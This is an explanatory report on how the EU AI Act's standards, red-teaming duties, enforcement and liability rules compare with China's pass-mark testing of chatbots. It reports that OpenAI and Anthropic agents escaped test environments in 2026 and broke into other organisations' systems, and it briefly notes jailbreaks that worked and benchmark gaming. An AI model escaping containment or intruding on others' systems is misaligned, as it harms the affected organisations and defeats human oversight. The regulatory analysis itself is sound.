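Suppose the bank that screens loan applications with Larkspur's chatbot is in Spain. The AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so Larkspur will have to meet requirements on risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no numerical threshold.

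In May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards to fill such gaps. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the drafts, borrowing from ISO's work where it can. National standards bodies and other interested groups comment on each draft during the enquiry stage, and a formal vote normally follows.

The Commission then checks whether the standard accurately reflects the law, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, and companies that follow the standard gain the presumption of conformity. The presumption is especially useful for a loan tool, because Larkspur can assess it without an outside auditor.

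EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to complete these steps. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026, and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Like ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 covers procedures, so Larkspur could follow it fully and still sell the bank an inaccurate tool.

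### Late standards and a delayed law

The standards were originally due in April 2025, but the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) records that the deadline moved to August 2026. Even EN 18286 missed the first date by more than fourteen months. Adam Leon Smith, a specialist in AI standards, says the delay arose because the subject is complicated, the standards bodies have limited resources, and agreement takes time in JTC 21, one of the largest European standards committees in memory. He adds that some of the Act's requirements have no counterpart in existing international work.

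CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to save time by skipping the formal vote on drafts that do well at the enquiry stage. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this measure exceptional and temporary. JTC 21 would deal with the enquiry comments in the next version, so a company could gain a presumption of conformity from a text with faults that commenters had already pointed out.

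The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, opened an inquiry into how transparent and inclusive the standard-setting process is. The complainant had questioned the Commission about the range of experts on JTC 21.

In 2026, the European Union delayed requirements in the Act through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, citing the "delayed availability of standards" as one reason. The requirements for Larkspur's loan tool will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

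Even the new dates may be tight. Several standards are expected only by April 2027, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*, and the Commission is drafting guidelines in case of further delays. EN 18286 took three months from adoption to official citation. At that pace, a standard adopted in April 2027 would give Larkspur only four or five months to adapt.

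Companies can comply without a standard, so legislators could have kept the original date. But companies would have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy meant, and some would have paid to redo the work once a standard appeared. The delay leaves other people with less protection. A Spaniard whom an AI tool wrongly rejects for a loan in 2027 will be able to rely on data protection law, but not on the Act's requirements for accuracy and human oversight.

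### Compulsory red-teaming

The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

Article 55 of the Act requires developers of these models to evaluate them with methods "reflecting the state of the art", including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Larkspur would break the law by skipping its red-team test even if it had never promised to run one, unlike in California.

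Article 55 doesn't specify how many hours of red-teaming are enough, and no harmonised standard for these models exists yet. Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice that fills some of the gap, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models. Its third and last chapter, on safety and security, is for developers of models with systemic risk.

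Under the safety chapter, Larkspur would have to examine four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control over the model. For each, it would define levels of risk in advance and decide which it could accept, leaving a margin for error. It would then test the model with methods such as question sets, red-teaming and uplift studies, and send the AI Office a report explaining why it considered the release acceptable.

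NIST dropped a similar demand for thresholds from the second draft of AI 800-1. The Code shows that a government can ask developers to set thresholds without choosing the levels itself, although a developer can still pick a lenient one.

The Code also expects developers to bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the developers can't find anyone qualified. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* summarises a workshop the AI Office held on how to decide who is qualified.

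OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

A company that refuses to sign the Code is still bound by Article 55. A developer that follows neither the Code nor a harmonised standard has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Signing the Code helps a developer demonstrate compliance, but it doesn't bring the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would.

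### The Commission's powers since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not penalise anyone under these rules. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information and, if the answers are inadequate, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Article 92 lets it request access to the model, including the source code. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

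The Commission can also fine a developer that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Larkspur's turnover is €2 billion, the Commission could fine it up to €60 million for skipping a test that would have cost about $2 million. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

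None of these powers requires developers to obtain a licence. The European Commission (2026) states that developers of advanced models must evaluate them before putting them on the EU market, but the developers run these evaluations themselves. Larkspur can release its model without waiting for an official to approve the results.

The AI Office may also struggle to check many of those results. Before its new powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Commission plans a European centre for evaluating models, but doesn't expect it to operate until 2027.

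On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions on Article 55 for developers of systemic-risk models, as Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

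### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have attracted the most attention because their agents got out of test environments in 2026 and broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the first requests to developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that one question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

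By 6 December 2026, the European Commission had not opened a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that the Commission was preparing to open one, perhaps in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The companies may have a good defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Recital 25, part of the Act's introduction, says legislators didn't want to undermine research. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent that escaped during development as having been put into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports this argument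 and the reply of an unnamed Commission official, who said, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but thinks the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked, has customers in the EU.

Before any agent escaped, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) had described doubts about whether the Act covers the development phase and how far its research exemption extends.

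Scannell's reading fits the wording of the exemption better. The Act excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but that phrase refers to a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and these were accidents. The Commission has a stronger argument under Article 55, which requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. If a company had already released the model that escaped, it could hardly claim that the model was still in development, and poor containment might count as a failure to assess and reduce its risks. The Commission's case is much weaker if nobody outside the company had used the model yet.

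Euractiv, which published *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, has also reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act. OpenAI did not thereby concede that the Act applied, since a company may report an incident as a precaution.

If the Commission loses this argument, the EU could fine a developer for inadequately red-teaming a product but not for an accident during the red-teaming, when the danger may be greater.

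### When a broken rule makes a product defective

Fines go to public funds, so an injured person still has to sue for compensation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. Unlike American negligence law, it makes manufacturers liable for defective products however careful they were.

Suppose the patient whose surgeons couldn't see her scans was in a hospital in Lyon. She would have to prove that Larkspur's chatbot was defective, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused it. The directive helps her prove the defect, because a court must presume that a product was defective if it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect people from the kind of harm the claimant suffered. Larkspur can then try to prove otherwise.

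Her lawyer would point out that Larkspur never ran the adversarial tests that Article 55 requires. Larkspur could reply that Article 55 regulates what developers do and isn't a safety requirement for the product, and that a chatbot isn't defective just because a criminal misused it. No court has settled either point.

Proving defectiveness would be simpler if the patient's injury came from a hospital's AI scanner that failed the Act's accuracy requirement, because that requirement clearly concerns the product. But the requirement won't apply to AI in medical devices until August 2028. Until then, failing to meet it can't trigger the presumption of defectiveness, though breaking existing medical device rules can. The late standards have therefore weakened some injured people's claims and delayed regulators.

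The directive could also help the Lyon patient prove her claim. If she presents a plausible case, the court can order Larkspur to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test records, and must presume a defect if Larkspur refuses. If the technology makes her case excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that she has shown to be likely.

Breaking a voluntary standard, including a harmonised one, doesn't trigger any of these presumptions. A court can still consider the standard when it decides how much safety people were entitled to expect, much as an American jury can consider NIST's guidance.

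Following a harmonised standard doesn't guarantee that Larkspur will win, either. It supports the company's claim that it obeyed the AI Act, but a product can obey the Act and still be defective. The EU's Court of Justice made a similar distinction in *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute over crushed stone that had damaged a building in Dublin. The court held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law, but its presumption of fitness did not bind an Irish court deciding whether the stone met the terms of a contract.

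### China's pass marks

China regulates public chatbots through a filing system. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the national internet regulator, before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In practice this covers most chatbots. The company tests its own service or hires someone to do it, then submits the results to a provincial office. Officials there may also question the model before the national regulator makes the final decision. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the process.

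TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, set out the tests in a technical document in February 2024. The document's successor, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and keeps much the same approach. The standard is only recommended, but a company that ignores it will have trouble getting its filing accepted.

The 2024 document set these minimum samples and marks:

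| What the company checks | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
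| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

An answer is unacceptable if it falls under any of 31 listed risks. The first group concerns "core socialist values" and includes inciting people to overthrow the state or harming the country's image. Other risks include discrimination, privacy breaches and theft of trade secrets. The overall score therefore measures political censorship as well as safety, and doesn't show how a model did on each.

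Other governments could usefully copy the limit on unnecessary refusals. A chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score on the questions it should refuse but fail on those it should answer. The questions it should answer include some about Chinese politics, history and culture, so a company can't pass by blocking every sensitive subject.

The marks are less precise than they look. A model that gives acceptable answers 89% of the time should fail, but has about one chance in six of scoring 90% or more on a random sample of 1,000 questions. The refusal mark is also lenient for serious harms. If a model refuses 95% of dangerous questions and each attempt is independent, someone who asks 14 of them has about an even chance of getting at least one answer.

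The tests also leave out most of what American and British government testers look for. The 2024 document urges companies to pay attention to malicious software, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that deceives people or copies itself, but it gives no pass mark for any of them. TC260 covers such dangers in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which is only guidance. The pass marks also do not measure how long a skilled attacker would need to find a jailbreak.

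In CAISI's 2025 tests, a common jailbreak usually worked even on DeepSeek's most secure model. CAISI tested downloaded models without the filters on DeepSeek's public chatbot in China, so the results may not apply exactly to that service. But anyone can download the models, and a filing for a public service in China does little to control how the weights are used abroad.

### Clear marks or broad duties

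A company preparing for a Chinese filing knows what score it needs, and a small company can budget for the work. Chinese officials can reject a service before anyone has used it. A European developer, by contrast, has to judge for itself what the "state of the art" requires. If Larkspur spends 200 hours on red-teaming and a rival spends 2,000, Larkspur may learn only from a Commission investigation that 200 was too few. A cautious developer may waste money on unnecessary tests, while a bolder one may test too little and hope the AI Office doesn't investigate.

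Companies can train their chatbots to meet a clear pass mark, and in China they even write their own question banks. Suppose Larkspur trains its chatbot on its own 2,000 questions until it answers 98% of them acceptably, but it answers only 80% of unseen questions acceptably. Larkspur would pass easily with a chatbot that should have failed. Secret questions from officials are a better check because companies can't train on them.

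A fixed mark also goes out of date. If someone invents a new kind of jailbreak, Larkspur's Chinese score stays the same until TC260 or the regulator changes the test. In Europe, Larkspur's duty changes as soon as testing for that jailbreak becomes part of the state of the art.

Europe's approach depends heavily on enforcement, and there is little evidence yet of how well that enforcement works. The AI Office has had its powers for only four months and has not announced a fine. China's system has screened hundreds of services, but this shows only that companies can meet the required marks. Testing whether the marks reduce harm would require comparing filed services with similar unfiled ones, using questions the companies hadn't seen.

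The two designs suit different dangers. Pass marks work reasonably well for frequent, easily graded failures, such as insulting answers or needless refusals, because a large sample gives a reliable failure rate. They work badly for help with building a biological weapon, because one success could be a disaster and attackers will keep changing tactics. A broad duty to keep looking for such dangers is better, but it could still include minimums, such as a set number of hours of testing by experts with a stated level of access to the model. A harmonised standard for general-purpose models could set these minimums, though CEN and CENELEC have yet to finish their overdue standards for high-risk systems.
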